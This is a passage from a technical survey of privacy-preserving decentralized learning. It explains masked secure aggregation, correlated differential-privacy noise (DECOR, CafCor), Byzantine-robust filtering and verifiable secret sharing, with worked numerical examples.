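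- If all three have, the peers reveal their shares of the three self-mask seeds. The self-masks add up to 28, and 44 − 28 = 16.
- If C has not, they reveal shares of A's and B's self-mask seeds and of C's private key. From 28 + 56 = 84 they subtract the self-masks, 81, and C's leftover masks, 87, which gives 13.

If C's 57 arrives late in the second case, the pairwise masks are removed but the self-mask remains, so the result is 47 rather than 3. This protection holds only if honest peers never reveal both kinds of share for the same peer.

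This is also why the mask key and the encryption key must differ. If C used one key for both, anyone who had recorded C's encrypted shares could decrypt them with the rebuilt key, recover C's self-mask seed, and remove both masks.

A malicious server can still tell some participants that C has vanished and others that it has not, and so collect both kinds of share. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore add a round in which participants sign the list of survivors. Each continues only if it sees at least $k$ signatures on the list it signed. To get two conflicting lists accepted, the server needs $2k$ signatures. Honest participants sign one list each, while $c$ accomplices can sign both, so among $n$ participants it can collect at most $n + c$. The updates stay private as long as

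$$2k > n + c.$$

With 100 participants and up to 33 accomplices, $k = 67$ satisfies the condition and still allows 33 participants to drop out.

Without a server, every peer receives every masked message, so any peer could use a rebuilt key to unmask an update. PPDL-PW, Ghavamipour and colleagues' serverless version, does not clearly prevent this. If a peer drops out after sending its masked update, the other peers rebuild its key, which can then unmask that update. The pseudocode does add a personal mask to each update, but it has no step for sharing that mask or removing it from the sum, and the security proof doesn't cover it. An implementation would need the full double-masking procedure and a way for peers to agree on who has dropped out.

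Agreement is harder when messages can take arbitrarily long. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) points out that Bonawitz and colleagues assume a synchronous network, where a participant that misses a deadline is treated as having dropped out.

Recovery also takes a lot of computing. In Bonawitz and colleagues' tests with 1,000 participants and 100,000 parameters, the server needed 4.9 seconds when nobody dropped out, 181 seconds when 10% did and 414 seconds when 30% did. With 300 participants missing, it had to regenerate 210,000 masks, one for each pairing of a missing participant with one of the 700 remaining participants. Each participant's computing time was about 1.7 seconds and barely changed with dropouts. A decentralized network has no server to do the recovery, so each peer has to do it.

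### How much randomness is necessary

Pairwise masking uses more random numbers than it needs. In the example without self-masks, A's masks amount to adding 3, since 30 + 70 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97. B's amount to adding 84 and C's to adding 10. These three numbers add up to 97, which is zero modulo 97. If a trusted party had handed out 3, 84 and 10, the peers would have sent the same messages. Only two of the numbers need to be random, because the third has to bring the sum to zero.

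Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience*, proved that no method with perfect secrecy can do better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks*, state the result in bits. For $K$ peers to compute one bit of the sum securely:

- each peer must send at least one bit;
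- each peer must hold at least one bit of key;
- all the peers together must hold at least $K-1$ independent key bits.

The first limit holds because only the peer knows its own update, so its message must carry the whole update. The second follows from Shannon's theorem that a perfectly secret message needs a key at least as long as the message. The limit on the total comes from counting the bits one peer receives. The other $K-1$ messages carry $K-1$ bits, but the peer may learn only one bit from them, the sum of the others' updates. Key bits must account for the remaining $K-2$, and the peer's own key adds one more, so the total is at least $K-1$ bits.

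An alternative is to run a server-based protocol $K$ times, with each peer acting as the server once. For each bit of the sum, ten peers would each send nine bits and hold ten key bits, and they would need 90 independent key bits in total. In the optimal scheme, each peer sends one bit and holds one key bit, and the total is nine independent key bits. It needs fewer bits because each peer's key both hides that peer's update and cancels the masks left in the sum of the others' messages.

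Collusion in this model is passive. A curious peer can obtain the updates and keys of up to $T$ others, but every peer follows the protocol and sends correct messages. $T$ can be at most $K-3$, because with one more accomplice the group would know every update except one and could get that one by subtraction. The model also assumes that every peer can reach every other without errors and that no peer drops out. The limits therefore don't measure the resources needed to resist Byzantine peers.

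Perfect secrecy requires large keys even at this minimum. With a million 32-bit parameters, each peer needs 4 megabytes of new key material every round, so the trusted party has to deliver a total of 400 megabytes per round to 100 peers over private links. Seeds avoid both the deliveries and the trusted party, but their secrecy is only computational. A 256-bit seed can produce at most $2^{256}$ different masks, far fewer than the number of possible updates, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could rule some updates out.

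The total can fall below $K-1$ if only some updates need protection. *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion* (Li, Zhang and Caire, 2025) gives an example with five peers, two of whom have updates to protect against certain groups of colluders. Three independent key bits per bit of the sum are enough in this example, instead of four, although four of the five peers must hold keys. Tolerating dropouts raises the total. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) presents a server-based scheme in which $N$ participants generate $N(T+1)$ random symbols for each symbol of the sum, where $T$ is the number of colluders. Ten participants with three colluders would generate 40 symbols.

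### Masks compared with shares

How much traffic masks save over secret sharing depends on the network. With a server, a participant uploads one masked update, whereas with secret sharing it would have to send full-length shares to many others. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected secret sharing of whole updates for this reason. In a fully connected network without a server, the gap is much smaller, because each peer has to send its masked update to all the others.

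The table compares the two methods for 100 peers and a million parameters of 4 bytes each. The traffic figures are simple counts that leave out encryption overhead and assume one share per parameter. Ghavamipour and colleagues measured the computing times for a million parameters.

| | Shamir shares of every parameter | Pairwise masks |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by each peer per round | 792 MB (shares, then sums of shares) | 396 MB, plus about 0.3 MB of keys and shares |
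| Setup | Secure links between all peers | A key agreement for each of 4,950 pairs, and secure delivery of key shares |
| Computing time, no dropout | 761 s | 0.77 s |
| Computing time, 30% dropout | 984 s | 11.25 s |
| Secrecy | Perfect, if the links are | Computational |

Packing several parameters into each share would narrow the traffic gap. Another practical advantage of masked messages is that every receiver gets the same one and it needs no encryption, so peers can broadcast or relay it. Each share has to be sent secretly to one receiver.

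Secret sharing usually requires private keys, as masking does, because peers need to encrypt the shares. But masking also requires a separate secret for every pair of peers, which means 499,500 secrets for 1,000 peers. *NET-SA* (2025) describes later protocols that reduce this number by pairing each participant with only some of the others. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) instead aims to do the setup once rather than in every round.

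When peers exchange updates only with their neighbours, the masks must cancel separately for each receiver. In *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024), each peer's neighbours agree in pairs on masks for the messages they send to that peer. To save traffic, they send only selected parameters. If only one neighbour selects a parameter, it can't be masked this way because no other neighbour can share a mask for it.

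Recovery from dropouts weakens the protection against collusion, as it does with Shamir shares of the updates themselves. Any $k$ colluders can rebuild A's key and self-mask seed and use them to uncover A's update.

### Why masked messages defeat outlier tests

Suppose C again reports 53 instead of 3. After subtracting its masks, it sends 63 instead of 13. This falls between the honest messages, 8 and 92, so it doesn't stand out. A test that discarded the largest message would remove B's honest one, and the masks in the remaining messages would no longer cancel, making their sum wrong.

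No other test on single messages can do better. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96, so the masked message is too, whatever the update was. A test that rejects ten of the 97 possible messages therefore rejects honest and false updates with the same probability, 10/97. When masks are generated from seeds, a practical test that did noticeably better would break the generator or the key agreement.

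Bonawitz and colleagues state the stronger result that all the messages together look uniformly random apart from their sum. Comparing messages with each other, as Krum and the median do, therefore doesn't help either.

That leaves only the total to inspect. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest repeating the round with different participants if the total is obviously malformed, but concede that an attacker who only doubles its values would be hard to notice. Their proof against malicious participants covers the privacy of honest updates, not the correctness of the sum. As with secret sharing, C can even choose the total if it sends last. Noise of limited size, drawn from the same seeds, would leave gross outliers visible but hide each update less completely.

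## Privacy noise generated from shared keys

Two peers can also use their shared seed to generate noise of limited size instead of a full-range mask. If each peer adds a little noise of its own, the average is differentially private. Masks alone don't provide differential privacy because they leave the exact total visible.

### The cost of independent noise

Suppose each of $n$ peers needs noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to hide its update. If the peers draw their noise independently, the average of the noisy updates contains noise of variance $\sigma^2/n$. This is local differential privacy, which requires no trust in anyone. In central differential privacy, a trusted party collects the raw updates and adds noise only to the average. A change in one peer's update changes the average by only $1/n$ as much, so noise of variance $\sigma^2/n^2$ gives the same protection. With 100 peers, the local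 method leaves 100 times as much noise variance in the average as the central method.

Byzantine peers make this noise more harmful. Ye and colleagues analysed decentralized training in which each honest peer clips its gradients to a maximum length $\tau$ and takes a step. The peer then adds independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of $s$ times the step size, to its model and sends the result to its neighbours. Each peer combines what it receives with a robust aggregation rule.

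They measure the rule's "mixing ability" against a weighted average of the honest updates alone. No peer can compute this average, but it serves as a benchmark. The contraction constant $\rho$ is the largest possible distance between the rule's output and the benchmark, divided by the distance from the benchmark to the farthest honest update. The skewness $\chi^2$ measures how unequally the benchmark weights count the honest peers across the whole network. The learning error that remains after long training is of the order of

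$$(\rho^2+\chi^2)(\tau^2+s^2),$$

plus a further term if $\tau$ is small enough to shorten honest gradients. Over many rounds $K$, the privacy loss $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\tau^2K/s^2$.

Without Byzantine peers, $\rho$ and $\chi$ can both be zero, and the noise averages out during training. With Byzantine peers, some error remains however long training runs, and it increases with the square of the noise level. A rule with better mixing ability reduces the effect of the noise. Clipping can have zero skewness, but the trimmed mean generally doesn't when peers have different numbers of neighbours.

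The analysis covers only mild attacks. To prove that the honest peers' models come together, Ye and colleagues need $\rho$ below $1/(8\sqrt{h})$ at best, where $h$ is the number of honest peers. With four honest peers, that limit is 0.0625. In the earlier example with honest values 2, 4, 5 and 6, the median was 0.75 from their mean and the farthest honest value was 2.25 from it, so $\rho$ measured against equal weights is at least a third, well above the limit.

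Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ImprovDML*, object that such rules can produce a model outside the range spanned by the honest ones, and that local differential privacy requires too much noise. They instead use rules that always return a point within that range, and a weaker privacy guarantee that protects similar inputs well and very different inputs less. But the new rules are guaranteed to work only if fewer than one in $d+1$ of a peer's neighbours are Byzantine, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, a peer would need more than a million neighbours to tolerate one attacker.

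Better rules can't remove the conflict entirely. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves a minimum error for any distributed algorithm that is both differentially private and robust. The proof builds a centralized procedure from the distributed algorithm and applies known limits on private centralized procedures. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that one term of the bound contains both the fraction of Byzantine participants and $\varepsilon$, so the effects of privacy and robustness on the error interact.

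### Noise that cancels between pairs

In *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (Sabater, Bellet and Ramon, 2020), each pair of linked peers exchanges Gaussian noise that one adds and the other subtracts. Each peer also adds a smaller amount of independent noise. The paper shows that the average can be nearly as accurate as under central privacy, without a trusted party, even if each honest peer exchanges noise with only a few randomly chosen others.

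Here are A, B and C again with 5, 8 and 3. They use ordinary decimal arithmetic, with no modulus.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Noise of A and B | +4 | −4 | | 0 |
| Noise of A and C | −3 | | +3 | 0 |
| Noise of B and C | | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Own noise | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| Message | 6.5 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 16.6 |

The pairwise noise hides the individual updates and disappears from the sum. The peers' own noise remains and protects the sum itself.

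How well A's update is hidden depends on how much of the noise the observer knows. An eavesdropper sees only the 6.5. B knows the noise it shares with A, so it can subtract 4 and get 2.5, which is A's 5 plus the noise A shares with C and A's own noise. If C also tells B the secret it shares with A, B can remove that noise too and get 5.5, which is A's 5 plus only A's own noise.

Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues (2024), in *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning*, turned this into a formal guarantee called secret-based local differential privacy, or SecLDP. Let $M(D)$ be the record of all messages that the peers send when they hold the data $D$, and let $S$ be the pairwise secrets that the attacker knows. The guarantee is the inequality for differential privacy, with both probabilities conditional on $S$:

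$$\Pr[M(D) \in A \mid S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A \mid S] + \delta.$$

The attacker can therefore read every message in the network, and only the secrets it doesn't know limit what it learns. An eavesdropper knows no secrets, a curious peer knows the ones it shares with others, and colluders together know every secret that involves any of them. If the attacker knows every secret, SecLDP becomes ordinary local differential privacy. For the same noise, $\varepsilon$ rises as the attacker learns more secrets, so a value of $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without a stated limit on collusion.

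*Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) keeps the same assumptions about secrets but replaces $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with a curve of the error rates an attacker must accept when trying to tell two datasets apart. This curve allows a more precise account of the privacy loss over many rounds.

### DECOR and incomplete cancellation

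Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues also designed DECOR, a serverless training method that uses this noise. Linked peers exchange seeds once, over encrypted connections. In every round, peer $i$ clips its gradient $g_i$ to length $\tau$ and computes

$$\tilde g_i = g_i + \bar v_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij} = -v_{ji}.$$

Here $\bar v_i$ is the peer's own noise, with variance $\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2$ for each parameter. $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, excluding the peer, and $v_{ij}$, with variance $\sigma_{\text{cor}}^2$, is the noise it generates from the seed it shares with neighbour $j$. The peer updates its model with $\tilde g_i$, sends the model to its neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own.

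If every peer is linked to every other and all models have equal weight, the pairwise noise cancels in a single round of averaging. In sparse networks, some of it remains. Suppose the peers form a ring, and each takes an equal average of its own model and its two neighbours' models. The noise it shares with those neighbours cancels, because the average includes both halves. But each neighbour also shares noise with a peer two steps away, whose model is not in the average. Two noise terms remain, each divided by three, with a combined variance of $2\sigma_{\text{cor}}^2/9$. Independent noise of the same size would leave three times that variance.

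The leftover noise enters the models and carries over into later rounds, where new noise is added to it. The halves still sum to zero across the network, so this noise doesn't directly shift the average of all the models. But it pushes the peers' models apart, so they compute gradients at slightly different points. The DECOR analysis shows that, for a class of functions that includes strongly convex ones, this effect shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of rounds, while the effect of the peers' own noise shrinks only as the inverse of that number. The leftover pairwise noise therefore slows training but has little influence on the final error.

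Sparse networks also need stronger pairwise noise. Against an eavesdropper, the privacy loss in one round, measured as a Rényi divergence (a measure of difference between distributions that is easy to add up over rounds), is proportional to at most

$$2\tau^2\left(\frac{1}{n\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2} + \frac{1-1/n}{\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2 + a\,\sigma_{\text{cor}}^2}\right).$$

The first term is the privacy loss from revealing the average, which only the peers' own noise protects. The second is the privacy loss from revealing how the updates differ, and enough pairwise noise makes it negligible. The algebraic connectivity $a$ measures how well connected the network is. For 16 peers, it is 16 if all are linked and about 0.15 in a ring, so each pair in the ring needs about 105 times the noise variance of a pair in the fully linked network for the same bound.

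If the attacker is a curious peer, the network must also stay connected when any one peer is removed. Otherwise, a peer might have the attacker as its only neighbour, and the attacker would know all of that peer's pairwise noise. When this condition holds and curious peers don't collude, DECOR's final error is on the order of $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, which is the best possible under central privacy, compared with $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ under local privacy.

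In experiments with 16 peers, DECOR came close to central privacy on rings, grids and fully connected networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the largest gap between central and local privacy was almost 10 percentage points, while DECOR was within one point of central privacy even on a ring. These experiments tested DECOR only against an eavesdropper, the weakest attacker in the analysis. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (Rodio, Chen and Larsson, 2025) later extended the approach by adjusting how peers' noise is correlated.

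Neither method defends against Byzantine peers, and DECOR still relies on plain averaging.

### CafCor: filtering noisy updates at a server

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) combines pairwise noise with a robust aggregation rule in a method called CafCor. A central server receives every message and runs the rule, so CafCor isn't decentralized. The server is untrusted in that it may try to learn participants' data and collude with Byzantine participants, but the guarantees still require it to follow the protocol and filter correctly.

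One round has five steps:

1. The server sends the current model to all participants.
2. Each participant computes its average gradient on a random batch of its data and clips it to length $\tau$.
3. It adds noise with the same formula as in DECOR, except that it shares noise with every other participant.
4. It mixes the result $\tilde g_i$ into a running average, called momentum: $m_i^{t} = \beta m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\tilde g_i^{t}$. It sends $m_i^t$ to the server.
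5. The server combines the messages with a filter called CAF and uses the result to update the model.

Momentum makes filtering easier because the noise is new each round, while honest gradients change more slowly. With $\beta = 0.85$, the noise variance in the running average eventually falls to about 8% of that in a single round.

CAF starts by giving every message a weight of 1. It computes the weighted mean and finds the direction in which the messages are most spread out, which is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix. It then reduces each message's weight according to its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and the farthest message's weight becomes zero. The filter repeats these steps until the weights add up to less than $n-2f$, where $f$ is the maximum number of Byzantine participants. It returns the weighted mean from the round in which the spread along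 the top eigenvector was smallest.

For the values 2, 4, 5, 6 and 1000 with $f=1$, the first mean is 203.4. The 1000 loses all its weight and the other values keep about 94% of theirs. The second mean is 4.25, and the spread is far smaller. After the next reduction, the weights add up to about 2.1, which is below the limit of 3, so the filter stops and returns 4.25, the mean of the honest values.

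With one parameter there is only one direction, and the filter's advantage appears with many. The robustness inequality introduced earlier limits a rule's error to $\kappa$ times the total variance of the honest updates, summed over all parameters. CAF's error is at most $\kappa$ times their variance in the single worst direction, with

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2.$$

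Privacy noise spreads in all directions, so its variance in any one direction is much smaller than the total. The messages of $n$ participants can differ from their mean in at most $n-1$ directions, however many parameters the model has. For large models, this reduction is therefore roughly a factor of $n$.

The table compares the leading error terms for strongly convex problems, without constants and logarithms. The last column shows their relative sizes for 100 participants, 10 of them Byzantine. The rates for central and local privacy are the best possible when no participants are Byzantine.

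| Method | Error due to privacy | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Central privacy | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| CafCor | $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 11 |
| Local privacy | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |
| CafCor with a trimmed mean instead of CAF | $fd/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | 1,000 |

CafCor is close to central privacy if only a few participants are Byzantine. If they are a fixed share of all participants, its advantage over local privacy stops growing as the network grows, and stays at about a factor of ten when that share is 10%. A separate error term, proportional to the Byzantine share $f/n$, comes from differences between participants' data, and better noise can't remove it.

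### Tests on images

The CafCor experiments compared these privacy models with 100 participants, of whom 5 or 10 were Byzantine. The participants trained a 431,080-parameter neural network for 30 rounds on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. All honest participants had similar data. The attackers used the "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) attack, which places false updates just within the normal spread of honest ones.

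With five attackers who kept their secrets from the server, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as central privacy without attackers. When the attackers shared their secrets with the server, participants had to add more noise, and accuracy fell by 8 points on MNIST but hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST. With ten attackers, collusion reduced accuracy more, but CafCor still performed much better than local privacy, which reached about 30% at best.

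These results are useful for comparison, but their privacy guarantee was very weak. It covered all of a participant's data, with $\varepsilon$ between 26.4 and 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Even at 26.4, the guarantee allows one participant's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 300 billion.

A second set of experiments compared CAF with other robust rules. Ten honest participants trained for 400 rounds, with $\varepsilon = 13.7$ for single data records. There were five attackers on MNIST and three on Fashion-MNIST. When attackers trained on false labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, almost the same as training without attackers. The trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median reached just above 50% at best. When attackers reversed the sign of their updates, CAF reached almost 80%, still the best result. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that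 averages several updates, matched CAF in only one of these cases. All the runs used central privacy, so they show how well CAF filters noisy updates but don't test it on pairwise noise.

### Limited noise and missing halves

A full-range mask makes every message equally likely, whatever the update. With limited noise, messages cluster around the updates they hide. If the total noise in a message has a standard deviation of 5, a peer whose update is 5 will send a number between −5 and 15 about 95% of the time. If C reports 53 instead of 3, its message will probably be far outside the range of the others, and a filter can reduce its weight. A false report of 12 would not stand out from the noise.

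This limit follows from the privacy requirement. The noise has to make any two updates that clipping allows look similar, including a false one and an honest one. With a small $\varepsilon$, a single message gives a filter almost no evidence against a false update that clipping allows. CafCor's filter relies on evidence from many parameters and, through momentum, from many rounds.

A Byzantine peer can also leave out its half of the pairwise noise. If C sends 3 without noise in the example above, the sum is 6.5 + 5.7 + 3 = 15.2 instead of 16.6. The error is small because the missing noise is small. With the full-range masks in the previous section, the same omission would have changed the total from 16 to 6, and could have changed it to any number from 0 to 96.

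CafCor's error bound allows for this. Each honest participant shares noise with up to $f$ Byzantine ones, and none of that noise is certain to cancel. For each parameter, it adds a variance of $f\sigma_{\text{cor}}^2/(n-f)$ to the average of the honest updates, which is one source of the factor $f+1$ in the error. Noise is also left uncancelled when the filter correctly removes a Byzantine message, because the honest messages still contain the other halves of its noise. Honest peers that drop out leave uncancelled noise too, which is why Sabater and colleagues designed an alternative to pairwise cancellation.

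Noise that fails to cancel can protect privacy. If at least one Byzantine participant keeps its secrets from the server, the server can't remove the noise that this participant shares with the honest ones. The honest participants could then do without noise of their own, but they can't safely rely on this because they don't know which participants are Byzantine or whether those participants collude with the server.

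### Detection experiments without a server

Palanciyan (2025), in *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied how privacy methods affect the detection of Byzantine peers. The thesis first derives a limit on detection when a neighbour is equally likely to be honest or Byzantine and the detector has only the neighbour's noisy message. If the message reveals at most $b$ bits about the update, it reveals at most $b$ bits about whether the neighbour is honest. With $b = 0.1$, any detector must be wrong at least 32% of the time, and with $b = 0$ it can only guess. The limit disappears once $b$ reaches one bit, which is very little for an update with thousands of parameters. The limit also assumes that Byzantine peers add the same noise as honest ones.

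In the experiments, 20 peers, two of them Byzantine, trained a small network on MNIST for 50 rounds. Each peer compared its neighbours' messages with their median and excluded neighbours that deviated too far too often. Palanciyan tested three privacy methods:

- independent Gaussian noise, with variances from 0 to 10,000;
- secure multiparty computation with pairwise masks, a form of additive secret sharing;
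- subspace perturbation, which hides updates behind random values that peers exchange once in encrypted form, with the same range of variances.

A false alarm is when an honest peer flags an honest neighbour, and a missed detection is when an honest peer fails to flag a Byzantine neighbour.

| Attack | Independent noise | Pairwise masks | Subspace perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False alarms rise with noise | Many false alarms | False alarms rise with noise |
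| Random updates | Both errors rise with noise | Both errors high at first, lower later | Both errors rise with noise |
| Random noise added to real updates | False alarms rise with noise; misses appear late, at high noise | Many false alarms at first, more misses later | False alarms rise with noise; misses appear late, at high noise |
| ALIE | Many false alarms at most noise levels; many misses at low noise | Many false alarms, few misses | False alarms rise with noise; many misses except at the lowest levels |
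| Reversed signs | Many false alarms at most noise levels; many misses at low noise | Many false alarms, few misses | False alarms rise with noise; many misses |
| False labels | Many false alarms at most noise levels; many misses at low noise | Many false alarms, few misses | False alarms and misses rise with noise |

Palanciyan concludes that stronger privacy makes detection worse, and the results for masks support this. Masked messages look random, so the detector flagged honest and Byzantine neighbours alike. It therefore missed few Byzantine neighbours, but not because it could distinguish them from honest ones. Strong independent noise had a similar effect under the last three attacks, where misses were common mainly at low noise levels.

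The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. With masks, test accuracy was 92.2% both without an attack and under ALIE, reversed signs and false labels. Independent noise with a variance of 10,000 also gave 92.2% in all but one case, although messages with that much noise contain almost nothing useful. The most likely explanation is that peers had excluded nearly all their neighbours and were each training alone. Palanciyan instead describes the accuracy with masks as stable.

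The experiments are also too erratic to rank the three methods. Without any privacy protection, accuracy was higher when attackers reversed the signs of their updates (97.3%) than when nobody attacked (94.3%), and it fell to 53.1% when attackers sent random updates. This detector was therefore unreliable even without privacy protection.

### CafCor without a server

As of December 2026, no serverless version of CafCor appears to have been published. DECOR works without a server but doesn't resist Byzantine peers. Ye and colleagues and Liu and colleagues protect privacy and resist Byzantine peers without a server, but they use independent noise. The closest successor is GISKARD, by Touat and colleagues, which combines differential privacy with a robust median and tolerates up to a quarter of peers being Byzantine. Its noise comes from small committees rather than pairwise seeds.

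In a fully connected network, each peer could in principle do the server's job by receiving every message and running CAF itself. It would then know about as much as a CafCor server that colludes with one participant. But a Byzantine peer could send different messages to different peers, who would then compute different models. The peers would need a way to agree on what each had sent, and all of them would have to repeat the filtering.

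Sparse networks are harder because each peer would filter only its neighbours' messages. As in the ring, those messages contain noise shared with peers elsewhere, so the noise doesn't cancel. Sparse networks also need more noise. Because CAF's error limit grows with the spread of the honest messages, the extra noise that protects privacy would also make Byzantine messages harder to filter out.

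## Detecting false shares and invalid inputs

Shares and full-range masks give a filter nothing to work with, but peers that use secret sharing can still catch cheats by checking how the hidden numbers relate to each other. They need to look for three kinds of fraud:

- A dealer, the peer that splits a secret, can hand out shares that don't fit together.
- A holder can alter a share before revealing it.
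- A peer can correctly share a value that no honest peer could have, such as 53 when values run from 0 to 10.

### Correcting altered shares

In the earlier Shamir example, A shared its 5 with the line $5+3x$ modulo 97, so A, B, C and D hold 8, 11, 14 and 17. If C reveals 20 instead of 14, the peers see 8, 11, 20 and 17. The line $5+3x$ still passes through three of these four points. No other line can, because it would share at least two points with $5+3x$, and two points determine a line. The peers can therefore recover the 5 and tell that C's share is false.

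Three shares would be enough to detect the fraud but not to correct it. No line fits 8, 11 and 20, but each pair of points gives a different line, with secrets of 5, 2 and 90.

Asharov and Lindell (2011), in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*, give the general rule. Two different polynomials of degree $t$ have the same value at no more than $t$ points, so the shares of two different polynomials differ in at least $n-t$ places. The peers can correct up to

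$$\frac{n-t-1}{2}$$

false shares, because with that few errors only one polynomial is close enough to what they see. A missing share counts half as much as a false one, since the peers know where the gap is.

To correct as many false shares as the threshold $t$, the peers need $n \ge 3t+1$. With 100 peers, $t$ can be 33. Trying every group of 34 shares would take about $6 \times 10^{26}$ attempts, but Shamir shares form a Reed-Solomon code, which has fast correction methods.

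The same methods work on sums of shares. When the four peers added their updates, they announced 49, 82, 18 and 51. If C announces a number other than 18, the other three still determine the total of 16, so C gains nothing by announcing last.

### Dealers that hand out inconsistent shares

Error correction works only if the shares were consistent to begin with. Suppose A gives 11 to B, 14 to C and 20 to D, but does not yet choose its own share. If A later reveals 8, a line fits the shares of A, B and C, so the secret is 5 and D appears to be lying, though it is honest. If A reveals 2 instead, a line fits the shares of A, C and D, so the secret is 93 and B, also honest, appears to be lying. A can thus choose between the two secrets after everyone else has shared theirs.

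Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. By the end of the sharing stage, the honest peers' shares determine a single secret, even if the dealer is Byzantine. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (BGW) described the classic method in 1988. In their method, the dealer hides its line inside a polynomial with two variables. For A's secret this could be

$$p(x,y) = 5 + 3x + 10y + 2xy,$$

where A picks 3, 10 and 2 at random. Setting $y=0$ gives the old line.

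| | Share ($y=0$) | Column A ($y=1$) | Column B ($y=2$) | Column C ($y=3$) | Column D ($y=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A ($x=1$) | 8 | 20 | 32 | 44 | 56 |
| Row B ($x=2$) | 11 | 25 | 39 | 53 | 67 |
| Row C ($x=3$) | 14 | 30 | 46 | 62 | 78 |
| Row D ($x=4$) | 17 | 35 | 53 | 71 | 89 |

Each peer receives its own row and column. Any two peers then have two values in common. B and C both hold 53, from B's row and C's column, and 46, from C's row and B's column. They can compare these values without learning anything new. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2022) sets out the protocol in five rounds:

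1. The dealer sends each peer its row and column.
2. Each pair of peers privately compares the two values they have in common.
3. A peer that finds a mismatch broadcasts a complaint with the values it holds.
4. If those values don't match the dealer's polynomial, the dealer broadcasts the complaining peer's entire row and column. That peer's share is now public.
5. The peers whose shares are still private check the broadcasts. A peer accepts if everything matches its own row and column, and if the dealer has published the row and column of at least one peer in every pair with conflicting complaints.

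With $n=3t+1$ peers, the dealer needs $2t+1$ acceptances. Otherwise, everyone treats its secret as zero.

Suppose A sends D a row in which every value is 3 too high, so it begins with 20 instead of 17. D then has 56 where B has 53, and both complain. If A publishes the correct row and column for D, then A, B and C accept. Those three are enough, and the secret is 5. If A publishes the false row, B and C see that it contradicts their columns and refuse to accept.

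Complaints don't expose an honest dealer's secret. An honest dealer only publishes the rows and columns of Byzantine peers, who already know them. One row and column reveal nothing about the secret. They contain three independent numbers, and the dealer chose three coefficients at random, so for every possible secret, exactly one choice of coefficients produces those numbers.

BGW works only if fewer than a third of the peers are Byzantine. Correcting false shares and broadcasting both require this limit. A broadcast must deliver the same message to everyone, and peers with only pairwise links and no signatures can't guarantee that once a third of them are Byzantine. Even if the peers already have a broadcast channel, the limit is the same for a method that must never fail.

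The protocol also requires a lot of communication. According to Decentralized Thoughts, the peers together receive on the order of $n^3$ numbers for each shared number in the worst case, and on the order of $n^2$ if everyone is honest. With 100 peers, the worst case is about a million numbers for a single parameter of a single update.

### Authenticating shares with a private key

A protocol can tolerate more Byzantine peers if it is allowed a tiny chance of error. In 1989, Rabin and Ben-Or's *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* introduced a way to authenticate shares that works no matter how much computing power the attacker has.

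In the additive example, A sent the share 71 to B. A now also picks two random numbers, say 7 and 10, as a private verification key and gives them to C. It gives B a tag for its share:

$$\text{tag} = 7 \times 71 + 10 = 22 \mod 97.$$

When B reveals its share and tag, C repeats the calculation. To pass off 72 as its share, B would need the tag 29, which is 7 more than 22, but B doesn't know that the multiplier is 7. For every possible multiplier, some constant gives 71 the tag 22, so B can only guess. If A never uses zero as a multiplier, the guess succeeds with probability 1/96. With a 64-bit prime instead of 97, the probability is about 1 in 18 quintillion. C learns nothing about the share from the key, because A chose the key independently. A must use a new constant for each share, or B could work out the key from two tags.

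A Byzantine dealer could give B a tag that doesn't match C's key, so that C later rejects an honest share. Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol lets B test for this in advance. Suppose the dealer gives B 20 tags and C the 20 corresponding keys. B picks ten at random, and C reveals those ten keys. If they all match B's tags, the test passes, and C will later accept the share if any of the other ten keys fits. The dealer can fool B only by preparing exactly ten good pairs, and B then has a 1 in 184,756 chance of picking those ten. If B finds a mismatch, it asks the dealer to broadcast the share.

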